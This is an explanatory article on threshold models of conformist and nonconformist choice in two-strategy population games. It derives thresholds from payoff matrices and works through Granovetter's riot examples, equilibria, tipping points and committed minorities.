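# Threshold models of conformist and nonconformist choice in two-strategy population games

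## What does it mean to follow or avoid the crowd by a threshold?

In game theory and sociology, a threshold model describes a population whose members each choose between two options after looking at what the others are doing. Some people take up an option once enough others have it, and some want it only as long as few enough do. A person's threshold is the share of the population at which she changes her mind. Following a fashion, getting a flu shot, signing a petition and joining a volunteer group can all work this way. The task is to work out from everyone's thresholds what the population will end up doing, which is often hard to guess from the individuals.

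Each of N people plays one of two strategies, A or B. The prevalence of A, written x, is the share of people currently playing A, so the share playing B is 1 − x. At each step, a randomly selected person looks at x, chooses A or B, and keeps that strategy until she is selected again. People react only to the current value of x, not to who is playing A, how long they have played it, or whether x is rising or falling.

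*From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) gives a realistic example in which people can enrol for a free flu shot. During the registration period they may book, cancel and book again. Strategy A is to have a booking and strategy B is to have none. Each appointment reminder is a chance to reconsider. Cancelling matters because the model needs people who can switch in both directions, and an injection can't be undone.

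### The two rules

Let τ (the Greek letter tau) stand for one person's threshold, a number between 0 and 1. Then:

- A conformist plays A when x ≥ τ, and B otherwise.
- A nonconformist plays A when x ≤ τ, and B otherwise.

When x lands exactly on the threshold, both rules give A. That is just a convention for ties.

*From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2023) illustrates the rules with a new vaccine. Nonconformists want it while coverage is low, because too few others are immune and they need to protect themselves. Conformists wait until a good share of the population has had it and they take it to be safe or normal. Suppose a nonconformist has a threshold of 0.4 and a conformist has one of 0.6. At 30% coverage, the nonconformist wants the vaccine and the conformist does not. At 80%, the conformist wants it and the nonconformist does not. At 50%,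 neither wants it, because the nonconformist thinks enough people are already protected and the conformist is still waiting for more people to get it.

Studies of vaccination have found both motives. Galizzi (2022), in *Bandwagoning, free-riding and heterogeneity in influenza vaccine decisions*, reports an online experiment in which 1,365 UK adults saw either no message or one of seven messages stating the vaccination coverage around them, at levels from 10% to 95%. The messages raised people's intention to get a flu shot more as the stated coverage rose to 75%, but the effect then levelled off, possibly because some people had begun to rely on others' immunity. In a computerised game about a hypothetical disease, the participants in *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions* became less likely to vaccinate after a round in which more of their group had done so. The US National Academies,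 drawing on older survey work, judged bandwagoning to be much more common than free riding. These findings all describe groups, so the fact that the average effect levels off at 75% does not show that any individual has a threshold of 0.75.

Thresholds also determine what counts as "common" or "rare". If two people agree that coverage is exactly 50%, the vaccine is common to someone with a threshold of 0.3 but not to someone with a threshold of 0.7. They differ in perceived prevalence, and neither is mistaken. Someone who believes that coverage is 70% when it is 50% is mistaken, because they misperceive x.

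### Thresholds other than one half

The words "conformist" and "nonconformist" suggest people who side with the majority and people who side with the minority. That is only guaranteed when the threshold is one half. Here is what four people would choose at five levels of prevalence:

| Prevalence of A | Conformist, τ = 0.2 | Conformist, τ = 0.7 | Nonconformist, τ = 0.3 | Nonconformist, τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
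| 10% | B | B | A | A |
| 25% | A | B | A | A |
| 50% | A | B | B | A |
| 75% | A | A | B | A |
| 90% | A | A | B | B |

As the share x of the population playing A rises past a player's threshold, a conformist switches from B to A, and a nonconformist switches from A to B. A conformist with a threshold of 0.2 therefore plays A when a quarter of the population does, even though A is the minority choice. A nonconformist with a threshold of 0.8 plays A when three quarters of the population does, even though A is the majority choice.

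The same thresholds also determine when each type plays B. A conformist with τ = 0.2 plays B only if more than 80% of the population does. A nonconformist with τ = 0.8 plays B only if fewer than 20% do. Both lean towards A and switch to B only when the population is in an extreme state. When between 20% and 80% of the population plays B, both types play A, so an observer who never saw the population outside that range could not tell them apart.

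A higher threshold has opposite effects on the two types, which is easy to overlook. It makes a conformist more reluctant to play A, since she needs more people to be playing it, and a nonconformist more willing, since she tolerates more people playing it. *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* (2022), which calls the threshold "temper", includes the same warning.

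A person can have a threshold even when other people are not the main thing on her mind. The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, illustrated this with umbrellas. Most people open one because it is raining. But some wait until a few others have done so, and a person in bad health, wearing a suit that only a dry cleaner can handle, will wait for fewer of them than most. Her health and her suit are part of why her threshold is low, so they do not compete with it as explanations. Because a threshold depends on such circumstances, it belongs to a person in a particular situation and may change in the next one. Granovetter added that the idea stops being useful when nearly all thresholds are at 0% or 100%, because then hardly anyone's behaviour depends on anyone else's.

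### Payoffs and best responses

Behind a threshold lie payoffs, meaning whatever a person gets out of each outcome, whether money, time, safety or approval. A payoff matrix is a small table of what she gets for each combination of her own strategy and another person's. Suppose A and B are two messaging apps, A is much the better one, and an app is worthless for reaching somebody who uses the other. Her matrix might be:

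| | The other person plays A | The other person plays B |
|---|---|---|
| She plays A | 4 | 0 |
| She plays B | 0 | 1 |

If she deals with everybody equally, app A earns her 4x on average and app B earns her 1 − x. When a quarter of the population uses A, A earns her 1 and B earns her 0.75, so she should use A. When a tenth uses A, A earns her 0.4 and B earns her 0.9, so she should use B. The two apps earn her the same, 0.8, when x is 0.2. She is the conformist from the table above, but she can still prefer the minority's app, because a good app that reaches a quarter of her friends is worth more to her than a poor one that reaches the rest.

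A person's best response is the strategy with the highest payoff for her, given what the others are playing now. She does not try to forecast how the population's choices will change, or how her own switch might influence others later.

The app example is a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other. In an anticoordination game, each player does best by choosing the opposite. Suppose two roads lead into town, a motorway (A) and a slow back road (B). A driver's payoff is 4 on the motorway and 1 on the back road if the other driver takes the other road, and 0 if they share a road. If a share x of drivers take the motorway, her expected payoff is 4(1 − x) on the motorway and x on the back road. When 70% of drivers are on the motorway, these payoffs are 1.2 and 0.7, so she joins the majority. She switches to the back road only once x passes 0.8, which makes her the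 nonconformist with the high threshold. In general, the four numbers in a person's payoff matrix determine both her type and her threshold. People in one population can have different matrices, so a conformist may well play against a nonconformist.

In both examples, the payoff from each strategy is a straight line when plotted against x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so one threshold is enough. Granovetter's condition was a little looser. The net benefit of an action could rise and fall as more people joined in, as long as it crossed zero only once. He gave an example that fails this condition, in which a stranger in town walks into an unfamiliar restaurant on a Saturday evening. She leaves if it is nearly empty, because that is a bad sign, or if it is packed, because the wait would be too long. She has two switching points, so she is neither a conformist nor a nonconformist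 in the sense used here. With enough people like her, the number of diners may never settle.

### Populations and equilibrium

The calculations above assume a well-mixed population, in which everybody interacts with, or observes, everybody else equally, regardless of friendship or location. This is a strong assumption, but it means that everyone responds to the same x, or very nearly so. Modellers differ on whether a person should count herself. In a group of ten with three A-players, a conformist who plays A and has a threshold of 0.3 keeps playing A if she counts herself, since x is exactly 0.3. If she counts only the other nine, she finds two A-players, or 22%, and switches to B. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi leave the person out of the count in their 2023 paper and include her in their 2026 paper. The difference is negligible in a town of 50,000.

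The one-at-a-time procedure is called asynchronous revision. Each person who gets a turn sees the result of all earlier switches, and x changes by at most 1/N per step. Under synchronous revision, everyone reconsiders at the same moment.

An equilibrium is a state in which nobody wants to switch. A group of six conformists and four nonconformists, all with a threshold of 0.5, has two equilibria. In one, the nonconformists play A and the conformists play B, so x is 0.4. Because this is below everyone's threshold, the nonconformists want to keep playing A and the conformists want to keep playing B. In the other, the conformists play A and the nonconformists play B, so x is 0.6, and again nobody wants to switch. Which equilibrium the group is in depends on where it started and the order in which people got turns.

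People in equilibrium need not be well off. If everybody in the messaging example has the same payoffs and uses app B, each gets 1, and nobody gains by moving to A alone. If they all used A, each would get 4. Granovetter replaced the unwieldy payoff matrix of a many-player game with a list of thresholds, one per person. This made large and varied groups much easier to analyse, but, as he acknowledged, the list does not show whether an outcome is good for anyone.

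### Where the idea came from

Economists were writing about both kinds of behaviour by the middle of the twentieth century. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, a survey of this literature, lists Harvey Leibenstein's 1950 article on bandwagon and snob effects in consumer demand, and Herbert Simon's 1954 article on voters who prefer to back the winner and voters who prefer the underdog. Models of segregation are another line of this work. James Sakoda developed a checkerboard model of social interaction in his 1949 dissertation and published it in 1971 in the first issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology*. Thomas Schelling's far more famous article on segregation appeared in the second issue. In *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, Hegselmann (2017) traces how Schelling came to be known as the inventor while Sakoda was forgotten, and doubts that this was inevitable.

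Granovetter took the idea of a threshold from Schelling, who used it to mean the number of neighbours of one's own colour who must leave before one leaves too. Granovetter's 1978 paper used a riot as its main example and extended the idea to strikes, voting, migration, the adoption of new technologies and decisions about when to leave a boring lecture. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit him with shifting attention from a group's average keenness to how keenness is distributed among its members.

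The people Granovetter described were mostly conformists. Evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through populations whose members revise them by simple rules, gave the nonconformist rule equal treatment. *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions* (Ramazi, Riehl and Cao, 2016) covers both rules, with social norms and innovations as examples of coordination, and traffic congestion and the division of labour as examples of anticoordination. In this literature, conformists are also called coordinators, and nonconformists anticoordinators. Usage varies elsewhere. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* uses "anticonformists" for people who avoid common choices and "nonconformist" for a different type.

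## How does a payoff matrix set a person's threshold?

In the messaging and driving examples, each threshold came from comparing two straight lines. The same comparison works for any four payoffs. Label one person's payoffs like this:

| | The other person plays A | The other person plays B |
|---|---|---|
| She plays A | a | b |
| She plays B | c | d |

She meets everybody equally often, so a share x of her encounters are with A-players and the other 1 − x are with B-players. Strategy A is at least as good for her as B when

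ax + b(1 − x) ≥ cx + d(1 − x).

Collecting the terms in x turns this into

(a + d − b − c)x ≥ d − b.

The right-hand side, d − b, is what she gains against a B-player by playing B instead of A. The bracket on the left, D for short, is the sum of that gain and a − c, which is what she gains against an A-player by playing A instead of B. Both are gains from matching the other player. Either can be negative, and so can D.

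If D is positive, dividing both sides by it gives x ≥ τ, where

τ = (d − b) / (a + d − b − c).

This is the conformist's rule. If D is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality and gives the nonconformist's rule, x ≤ τ, with the same formula for τ. In both cases, choosing A earns her D(x − τ) more than choosing B, so the size of D measures how quickly the stakes grow as x moves away from her threshold. For the messaging apps, with payoffs of 4, 0, 0 and 1, D is 5 and d − b is 1, so τ is 0.2, as before.

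Aghaeeyan and Ramazi build their 2026 model on this formula. Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, derive the same one for people on a network, where x is the share of a person's neighbours who play A. They also point out that when two people with the same matrix play a coordination or anticoordination game, τ is the probability of playing A in the mixed Nash equilibrium. If each plays A with that probability, neither has a reason to prefer one strategy to the other.

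### Three matrices

In a stag hunt, a hunter can hunt a stag (A), which takes two people, or catch hares alone (B). Let the payoffs a, b, c and d be 4, 0, 3 and 2. A stag hunter whose partner hunts hares gets nothing, and a hare hunter does a little better when nobody else is hunting them. Here D = 4 + 2 − 0 − 3 = 3 and d − b = 2, so the hunter is a conformist with τ = 2/3.

In a hawk-dove game, two individuals want the same thing, and each can fight for it (A) or give way (B). Two fighters get 0 each, and two individuals who both give way get 2 each. If only one fights, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 1. Then D = 0 + 2 − 4 − 1 = −3 and d − b = −2, so the player is a nonconformist, again with τ = 2/3.

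In a prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate (A) or defect (B). With payoffs a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, D is −1 and d − b is 1, so τ = (d − b)/D = −1. Because D is negative, a player chooses A only when x ≤ −1. But x is the share of the population playing A and can't be negative, so she never chooses A.

The average earnings from A and from B in the three games are:

| Prevalence of A | Stag hunt: A, B | Hawk-dove: A, B | Prisoner's dilemma: A, B |
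|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2 | 4, 2 | 0, 1 |
| 1/2 | 2, 2.5 | 2, 1.5 | 1.5, 3 |
| 2/3 | 2.67, 2.67 | 1.33, 1.33 | 2, 3.67 |
| 4/5 | 3.2, 2.8 | 0.8, 1.2 | 2.4, 4.2 |
| 1 | 4, 3 | 0, 1 | 3, 5 |

The stag hunter and the hawk-dove player share a threshold but want opposite things at every prevalence except two thirds.

Swapping the strategy labels can change a person's threshold, but not whether she is a conformist or a nonconformist. If giving way were strategy A, the hawk-dove player would still be a nonconformist, but her threshold would be 1/3, because "at most two thirds fight" is the same condition as "at least one third give way".

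### Thresholds outside the range

For τ to lie strictly between 0 and 1, the two gains from matching must have the same sign. Both are positive in a coordination game and both are negative in an anticoordination game. In a prisoner's dilemma the signs differ, because defecting pays more against anybody. As Xia and colleagues observe, D can then be positive, negative or zero, and B is the best response regardless. Here is one example of each:

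| Payoffs a, b, c, d | D | τ | She plays A when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 5, 1 | −1 | −1 | x ≤ −1, so never |
| 4, 0, 5, 2 | 1 | 2 | x ≥ 2, so never |
| 4, 0, 5, 1 | 0 | none | never, since B always earns 1 more |

In the last row, the denominator is zero. The two payoff lines are parallel, so whichever strategy is better at one prevalence is better at all of them, and there is no threshold to calculate. The person then plays A if b ≥ d and B otherwise.

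Although the first two people both always defect, the distinction between the first as a nonconformist and the second as a conformist matters if their payoffs change. Suppose a sponsor pays each of them 1.5 for playing A, whatever anyone else does. This adds 1.5 to both a and b, which leaves D unchanged and brings both thresholds to 0.5. The first person now plays A when at most half the population does, and the second when at least half does. The third always plays A.

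*Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) and other work on these games use the word "stubborn" for people whose choice never depends on anyone else's. The 2021 paper includes them by allowing thresholds outside the range from 0 to 1, while Aghaeeyan and Ramazi exclude them by keeping all thresholds strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who always plays A could also be treated as a conformist with a threshold of 0. Someone who always plays B is harder to represent within the range, because ties go to A, so even a conformist with a threshold of 1 will play A if everybody else does. Granovetter gave people who would never riot a threshold of 100%, which works as long as a person counts herself, since the share rioting can't reach 100% without her.

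### What a threshold leaves out

The threshold τ depends only on the ratio between the two gains from matching. Adding the same amount to a and c, adding the same amount to b and d, or multiplying all four payoffs by a positive number leaves τ unchanged, so many different matrices lead to the same choices.

Games with the same threshold need not lead to the same welfare. Subtracting 3 from a and c in the stag hunt changes the payoffs to 1, 0, 0 and 2. The threshold is still 2/3, so the hunter makes the same choice as before at every prevalence. But in the original game everybody gets 4 if all play A and 2 if all play B, while in the new game they get 1 if all play A and 2 if all play B. The best outcome has switched from everyone playing A to everyone playing B, but observing people's behaviour would not reveal the change.

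Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012), in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, use this freedom to compress a conformist's whole matrix into one number. In the notation used here, her payoffs become 1 − τ for matching on A, τ for matching on B, and 0 for a mismatch. They prove that best responses to these payoffs are the same as a threshold rule. This is a convenient way to predict choices, but it would be a mistake to read the compressed payoffs as welfare. They make a conformist with a threshold above one half look better off when everybody plays B, and the stag hunter, whose threshold is 2/3, is better off when everybody plays A. (What a threshold above one half does imply is that B is her risk-dominant strategy, the best response when half the others play each.)

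A person's threshold does not show how much other people's choices help or hurt her regardless of her own choice. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, plotted the payoffs from two choices against the number of people making each. Schelling wrote that knowing only where a person's curves cross gives "an algebraic sign, not a number" for her. That is enough to find possible equilibria but not to add up anyone's benefits.

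The helmets in Schelling's title come from a hockey player quoted in *Newsweek*, who didn't wear one because the other players didn't, and thought nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. If wearing a helmet is strategy A, both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma fit his account, because in both games everyone is better off if all wear helmets, but nobody wants to be the first. With stag-hunt payoffs, the league could drop its rule once more than two thirds of players wore helmets, and they would keep wearing them, whereas with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs they would stop as soon as the rule ended. A threshold can therefore indicate whether the better outcome would need permanent enforcement, but not which outcome is better.

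A threshold also doesn't show how much is at stake. If every payoff in the stag hunt were a hundred times larger, τ would still be 2/3. But a bonus of 0.5 for playing A would lower the threshold to 1/2 in the original game and only to 0.665 in the scaled-up one, so anyone planning to subsidise a strategy needs to know the payoffs as well as the threshold. Granovetter also remarked that two rioters can arrive at the same threshold from different costs and benefits, so they may have little in common politically.

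### Ties, and whether to count oneself

Ties are rare in large populations with varied thresholds, but they can matter a lot when many people share the same threshold. Suppose 30 stag hunters, all with τ = 2/3, count themselves in x, and 20 of them are playing A. Both strategies now earn the same. If ties go to A, the first B-player to get a turn switches, which takes x above the threshold, and eventually all 30 play A. If ties go to B, the first A-player to get a turn switches, and all 30 end up playing B. Xia and colleagues have people keep their current strategy in a tie, so nobody would switch. *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents* (Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues, 2019) treats both strategies as best responses, so either choice is allowed. The payoffs give no reason to prefer any of these conventions. With 100 hunters a tie would be impossible, because two thirds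 of 100 is not a whole number.

Whether a small group settles can depend on whether people count themselves. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi, 2022) gives an example with three people who each pick the less common of two colours, counting their own. If two have red and one has blue, the first red to get a turn switches to blue. Now there are two blues, so the next blue to get a turn switches to red, and so on for ever.

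The problem arises because she treats x as fixed, even though her own switch changes it. If she looked only at the other two, she would see one red and one blue and have no reason to switch. The lone blue would see two reds and also stay put. Ramazi and Roohi (2022), in *Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators*, attribute the endless flipping in an earlier model of nonconformists to the same cause, and leave each person out of her own count. Their examples of mixed populations keep fluctuating without self-counting, so it does not explain all fluctuations in small groups.

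### Two senses of perceived prevalence

In the formula for τ, a person's payoffs determine perceived prevalence, meaning that person's own standard for what counts as common. The messaging user and the stag hunter have different payoffs, so better information about x would not make them agree on what is common.

Misperceiving x, however, can make someone choose the strategy with the lower payoff. Suppose 70% of the population plays A and the stag hunter believes that 60% does. She plays B and earns 2.7, when A would have earned her 2.8. Ramazi and Roohi note that people in these models don't need to know x exactly, only which side of their threshold it is on. So if 90% played A, underestimating x by the same 10 percentage points wouldn't lower her payoff.

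If she always underestimates x by 0.1, her estimate reaches 2/3 only when x reaches about 0.77, so she plays A just as someone with accurate beliefs and a threshold of 0.77 would. The same error also raises the hawk-dove player's effective threshold to 0.77, but it makes her play A more often, because she still thinks A is rare enough to play when 75% of people are playing it.

Errors can also be proportional. If people notice only half of the A-players and take the rest for B-players, a conformist with a threshold of 0.3 acts as if it were 0.6. The stag hunter's effective threshold becomes 4/3, so she never plays A. Errors like this are more likely for some choices than others. Schelling pointed out that it is easy to see who wears a jacket and tie to work, but finding out who is vaccinated requires asking people to roll up their sleeves. He usually assumed that people saw others' choices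 without serious bias, an assumption he called "a special case".

Seeing only part of the population can have the same effect. In the model from *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences*, people judge the prevailing norm from the neighbours they can see. Someone with five visible neighbours, four of whom play A, may estimate x at 80% when it is actually 50%. But 80% is the right number for her to use if her payoffs come only from her interactions with those five neighbours.

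An observer can't tell from choices alone whether someone misperceives x or has a different threshold. Suppose two conformists both switch to A when x reaches 77%. The first has a threshold of 77%, while the second has a threshold of 2/3 but underestimates x by 10 percentage points. They behave identically until someone announces the true figure. If x is 70% at the time of the announcement, the second person switches to A and the first does not. This difference matters for the field evidence on misperceived norms discussed later.

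People can also be wrong about their payoffs. Schelling noted that parents deciding against a vaccine ought to care how much safety other people's vaccinations provide, but may have a better idea of how many people are vaccinated than of the risk. Such parents could know x perfectly and still switch at the wrong point. Granovetter defined the threshold as the point where *perceived* benefits overtake *perceived* costs, so it already includes this kind of error.

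People can even end up better off when they all make the same mistake. In a large population of the hawk-dove players above, x ends up near 2/3, where both strategies earn 1.33. If all the players overestimated x by 0.1, fighting would stop spreading once about 57% of them fought. Fighters would then earn 1.73, and those who give way would earn 1.43. In Schelling's example, a radio announcer exaggerates how bad the roads are after a blizzard. Many people stay at home, and those who drive are pleasantly surprised.

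### When one threshold is not enough

Average payoffs are straight lines in x when they come from separate encounters between two people. Many activities involve larger groups. Suppose people meet in random groups of three, and playing A means contributing to a task at a cost of 1. If enough of the three contribute, each of them gets 3, including anyone who did nothing. A person's contribution pays off only if it makes the difference between success and failure, so she should contribute when the chance of that is at least one third. In a large population:

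| Contributors needed | Chance that hers makes the difference | She plays A when |
|---|---|---|
| One | (1 − x)² | x is at most 0.42 |
| Two | 2x(1 − x) | x is between 0.21 and 0.79 |
| All three | x² | x is at least 0.58 |

None of these chances is linear in x, but a task that needs one contributor still makes her an ordinary nonconformist, and a task that needs three makes her an ordinary conformist. Only the task that needs two gives her two switching points, like the stranger in the restaurant. When few people contribute to that task, her effort is probably wasted, and when most do, it is probably unnecessary.

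Schelling's example with this shape is a committee meeting. Attending is pointless if there will be no quorum and unnecessary if the room will be full, so people go only when they expect a middling turnout. Spraying insecticide can work the same way, because one person's spraying achieves little if no neighbours spray, and hardly any insects are left to kill if they all do. The outcome for people with two thresholds depends on details covered in a later section.

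Strongly curved payoffs can still give a person one threshold, because only the difference between the two payoff curves affects the choice. Schelling's example is daylight saving. Whichever time a person keeps, life is easiest when everyone else agrees on a time and hardest when they are evenly split, so both curves are U-shaped. But the curves cross only once, and daylight saving is the better choice when enough others have adopted it, so the person is a conformist.

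Writing τ as a fixed share of the population also assumes that people respond to shares rather than headcounts. Suppose, in a variation on another of Schelling's examples, that each whaling crew will help pay for a lighthouse once 20 other crews have agreed to. In a fleet of 51, that is 40% of the others. If the fleet grows to 101, the threshold falls to 20%, although the crews' preferences have not changed.

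## Where does a population of conformists settle?

A population of conformists settles at a point that depends on how their thresholds are spread. Let F(x), the share preferring A, be the fraction of people whose thresholds are at or below x. These are the people who would choose A if asked when prevalence is x. A rise in x can only add to them, so F never falls as x increases. (Statisticians call F the cumulative distribution function of the thresholds.)

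Suppose a large town is choosing between the two messaging apps, and 40% of residents much prefer A. Their payoffs are 4, 0, 0 and 1, as before, so their threshold is 0.2. The other 60% prefer B, and their payoffs of 1, 0, 0 and 2 give a threshold of 2/3.

Whether A gains or loses users depends on whether F(x) is above or below x. Say that a share p of the town uses B but would rather use A, and a share q uses A but would rather use B. Then F(x) = x + p − q. The next person to get a turn switches to A with probability p and to B with probability q, so A tends to spread when F(x) is larger than x and to shrink when it is smaller. In the town this gives:

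| Prevalence of A | Share preferring A | What happens to A |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 0% | Dies out |
| From 20% to just under 40% | 40% | Grows to 40% |
| 40% | 40% | Stays at 40% |
| Above 40%, below two thirds | 40% | Shrinks to 40% |
| Two thirds or more | 100% | Takes over |

### The diagonal

The equilibria are usually found by plotting F(x) against x, along with the diagonal where F(x) = x. Prevalence rises where the curve is above the diagonal and falls where it is below, so the equilibria are the points where the two meet. Granovetter assumed that people revise in rounds, so that if a share r of a crowd has joined by one round, a share F(r) will have joined by the next. On the graph, each round is a vertical step from the diagonal to the curve, followed by a horizontal step back to the diagonal. The steps get shorter as they approach an equilibrium.

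At an equilibrium, F must meet the diagonal, and the people playing A must be the ones who prefer it at that prevalence. If 40% of the town used A but all of them belonged to the group that likes B better, F(x) would still equal x, but nearly everyone would want to switch. Prevalence would stay near 40% while the two groups switched strategies.

In the town, the curve jumps upwards through the diagonal at 20%. At exactly 20%, the people who like A better are indifferent between the apps, so if half of them use each one, nobody gains by switching. But one extra user of B is enough to make A die out, and one extra user of A is enough to make it grow to 40%. This makes 20% a tipping point, and there is another at two thirds.

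If thresholds vary smoothly, the curve has no jumps, and its slope shows which crossings are tipping points. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) gives the standard test, which is that a crossing is stable if the slope of F there is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. For example, suppose one percentage point more of the population starts playing A. The change grows if this makes another 1.5 points of the population prefer A, but fades if it makes only another 0.5 points do so.

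Aghaeeyan and Ramazi prove that a large population has exactly one tipping point between each pair of neighbouring stable equilibria, barring the coincidence that a threshold exactly equals one of the heights of the curve. Each stable equilibrium attracts all the starting points between the tipping points on either side of it. When all thresholds are strictly between 0 and 1, nobody prefers A at x = 0 and everybody does at x = 1, so all B and all A are both equilibria.

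A stable split, like the one at 40%, requires people to have different thresholds. Ramazi and Cao (2020), in *Convergence of linear threshold decision-making dynamics in finite heterogeneous populations*, show that variety in thresholds can produce several equilibria in which some people play A and others B. In a town where everybody had a threshold of 0.2, they would all prefer the same app at any given time, so no split could last.

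### Two nearly identical crowds

According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling's main finding was that a population may have several equilibria. Granovetter asked which one a crowd reaches when nobody has acted yet. It reaches the lowest stable crossing on this graph, because participation rises from zero and stops at the first stable crossing.

His example is 100 people milling around in a square. Each person's threshold is the number of others she must see rioting before she joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot.

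Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot now ends with one rioter. The instigator still breaks a window, and everyone else is waiting for at least two people to riot.

Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as decent citizens watching "a demented troublemaker". Both reports would explain the outcome by the character of the crowd, even though the two crowds are almost the same. The second crowd could even sustain a full riot, because if all 100 people were already rioting, each would see 99 others doing so and continue. But nobody in it will join a lone rioter, so a riot that starts with one person doesn't spread.

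Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state that everyone in a group of N will join if, for every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people have thresholds of L or less. Granovetter's first crowd only just meets this condition. At every step, the people willing to riot outnumber those already rioting by exactly one, so a gap anywhere in the thresholds stops the riot. If the person with threshold 50 had a threshold of 51 instead, the riot would end with 50 people.

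A lead of one person in 100 disappears in a very large population. With thresholds spread perfectly evenly, F then lies on the diagonal, so every prevalence is an equilibrium, as Fontanari notes. Slight departures from evenness change where the population settles. Fontanari considers thresholds for which F(x) is x raised to some power. With a power of 0.9, the average threshold is about 0.47, the curve is above the diagonal, and any small start grows until everyone has joined. With a power of 1.1, the average threshold is about 0.52, and any start short of the whole population dies away.

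Real crowds are also unlikely to have thresholds as tidy as 0, 1, 2 and so on. Granovetter supposed that a city had equal numbers of people with each threshold from 0% to 99%, and that crowds of 100 formed at random. About 37% of these crowds would contain no instigator, and about 14% would contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So about half of all crowds would end with no rioters or just one. A second paper by Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, gives a formula that can be used to calculate the chance of a full riot. If a crowd has one instigator and the other 99 thresholds fall at random between 0% and 100%, the chance that all 100 people riot is exactly 1%. With ten instigators, it is 10%.

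Granovetter used this to question a common way of explaining riots. The sociologist Seymour Spilerman had found that the American cities with the most racial disorders in the 1960s were mainly those with the largest Black populations, and had attributed this to individuals' propensity to riot. Granovetter suggested instead that bigger populations have more incidents, each of which could grow into a large riot. If one incident in ten does so, a city with one incident has a 10% chance of a large riot and a city with ten has a 65% chance, even if their residents have the same thresholds. This is only a possible mechanism, because Granovetter had no data on anyone's threshold.

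### The same average with a different spread

To test whether these results depend on an artificial list of thresholds, Granovetter also tried the bell-shaped normal distribution, which one might expect if nothing in particular distorts people's preferences. He kept the average threshold at 25 in a crowd of 100 and varied the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds are spread. Thresholds below 0 count as 0.

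As the standard deviation rises, the number of rioters increases slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at about 12.2. Beyond that, the number of rioters slowly declines towards 50, because when the spread is very large, about half the crowd would riot whatever others did and the rest never would.

The graph shows why the leap occurs. With a standard deviation of 12, the curve crosses the diagonal at a stable equilibrium of about four rioters, a tipping point just below nine, and another stable equilibrium near 100. A crowd that starts with no rioters stops at about four. As the standard deviation grows, the low equilibrium and the tipping point move towards each other, and they merge at 12.2. At 12.5 both are gone, and the riot grows to nearly 100 people. The two crowds each contain about two people who would riot unprompted, so an observer would have little reason to expect different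 outcomes. Granovetter admitted that he knew of no sociological counterpart to the merging of the two crossings.

Groups with similar average preferences can therefore do opposite things, so it is risky to infer what a group's members wanted from what the group did. Granovetter applied this to family planning programmes in Korean villages, where women might adopt contraception only after a certain share of their neighbours had. A programme could succeed in one village and fail in another with nearly the same average attitudes, and analysts might waste effort looking for a fault in how the failed programme was run.

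The same merging of crossings can occur when a population gains committed members, who play A whatever anyone else does. Ishikawa and Fontanari work through a case in which the other members' thresholds cluster around one half, with F(x) = 3x² − 2x³. Without any committed members, the equilibria are 0, 1/2 and 1, and 1/2 is the tipping point. If a share s is committed, the share preferring A becomes s + (1 − s)F(x). Starting from the committed members alone, the population ends up as follows:

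| Committed to A | Final prevalence of A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 16.7% |
| 11.1% (one ninth) | 25% |
| Anything more | 100% |

When people are free to switch back, the tipping point for A is 50%. If 20% of the population played A, for example, only about 10% would prefer it, and A would die out. But slightly more than one ninth (about 11%) is enough if those people never switch back, because they keep recruiting people with low thresholds, who then help to recruit the rest. This boundary is sharp only in very large populations. In smaller ones with randomly drawn thresholds, Ishikawa and Fontanari find a range of committed shares for which A may either stall or take over. The range narrows with the square root of the population's size, so a population 100 times larger has a range about a tenth as wide.

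### Why the switching stops

So far we have treated x as moving smoothly. In a finite population that revises one person at a time, x moves up or down in single steps, and it is not obvious that people ever stop switching. Ramazi and Cao proved that a well-mixed population of conformists, from any starting point, reaches an equilibrium, where switching stops, after a finite number of steps.

We can show why by converting each person's threshold into a headcount T, the number of others who must be playing A before she will. For example, with a threshold of 0.5 in a group of 11, T is 5. We then score each state of the population as the number of pairs of A-players minus the sum of the A-players' values of T.

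Suppose someone gets a turn while k others are playing A. If she switches to A, she forms k new pairs and adds her own T to the total, so the score changes by k − T. She switches to A only if k is at least T, so the score can't fall. Switching to B changes the score by T − k, and she does this only if k is less than T, so the score rises. A finite population has finitely many states, so the score can't rise forever. Once it has stopped rising, the only possible switches are ties, which go to A. Each one turns a B-player into an A-player, so there can be at most N of them, after which nobody wants to switch.

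Mathematicians call a score like this a potential function. The argument works for any order of play, as long as everyone keeps getting turns. Ramazi and colleagues proved that conformists on networks also settle.

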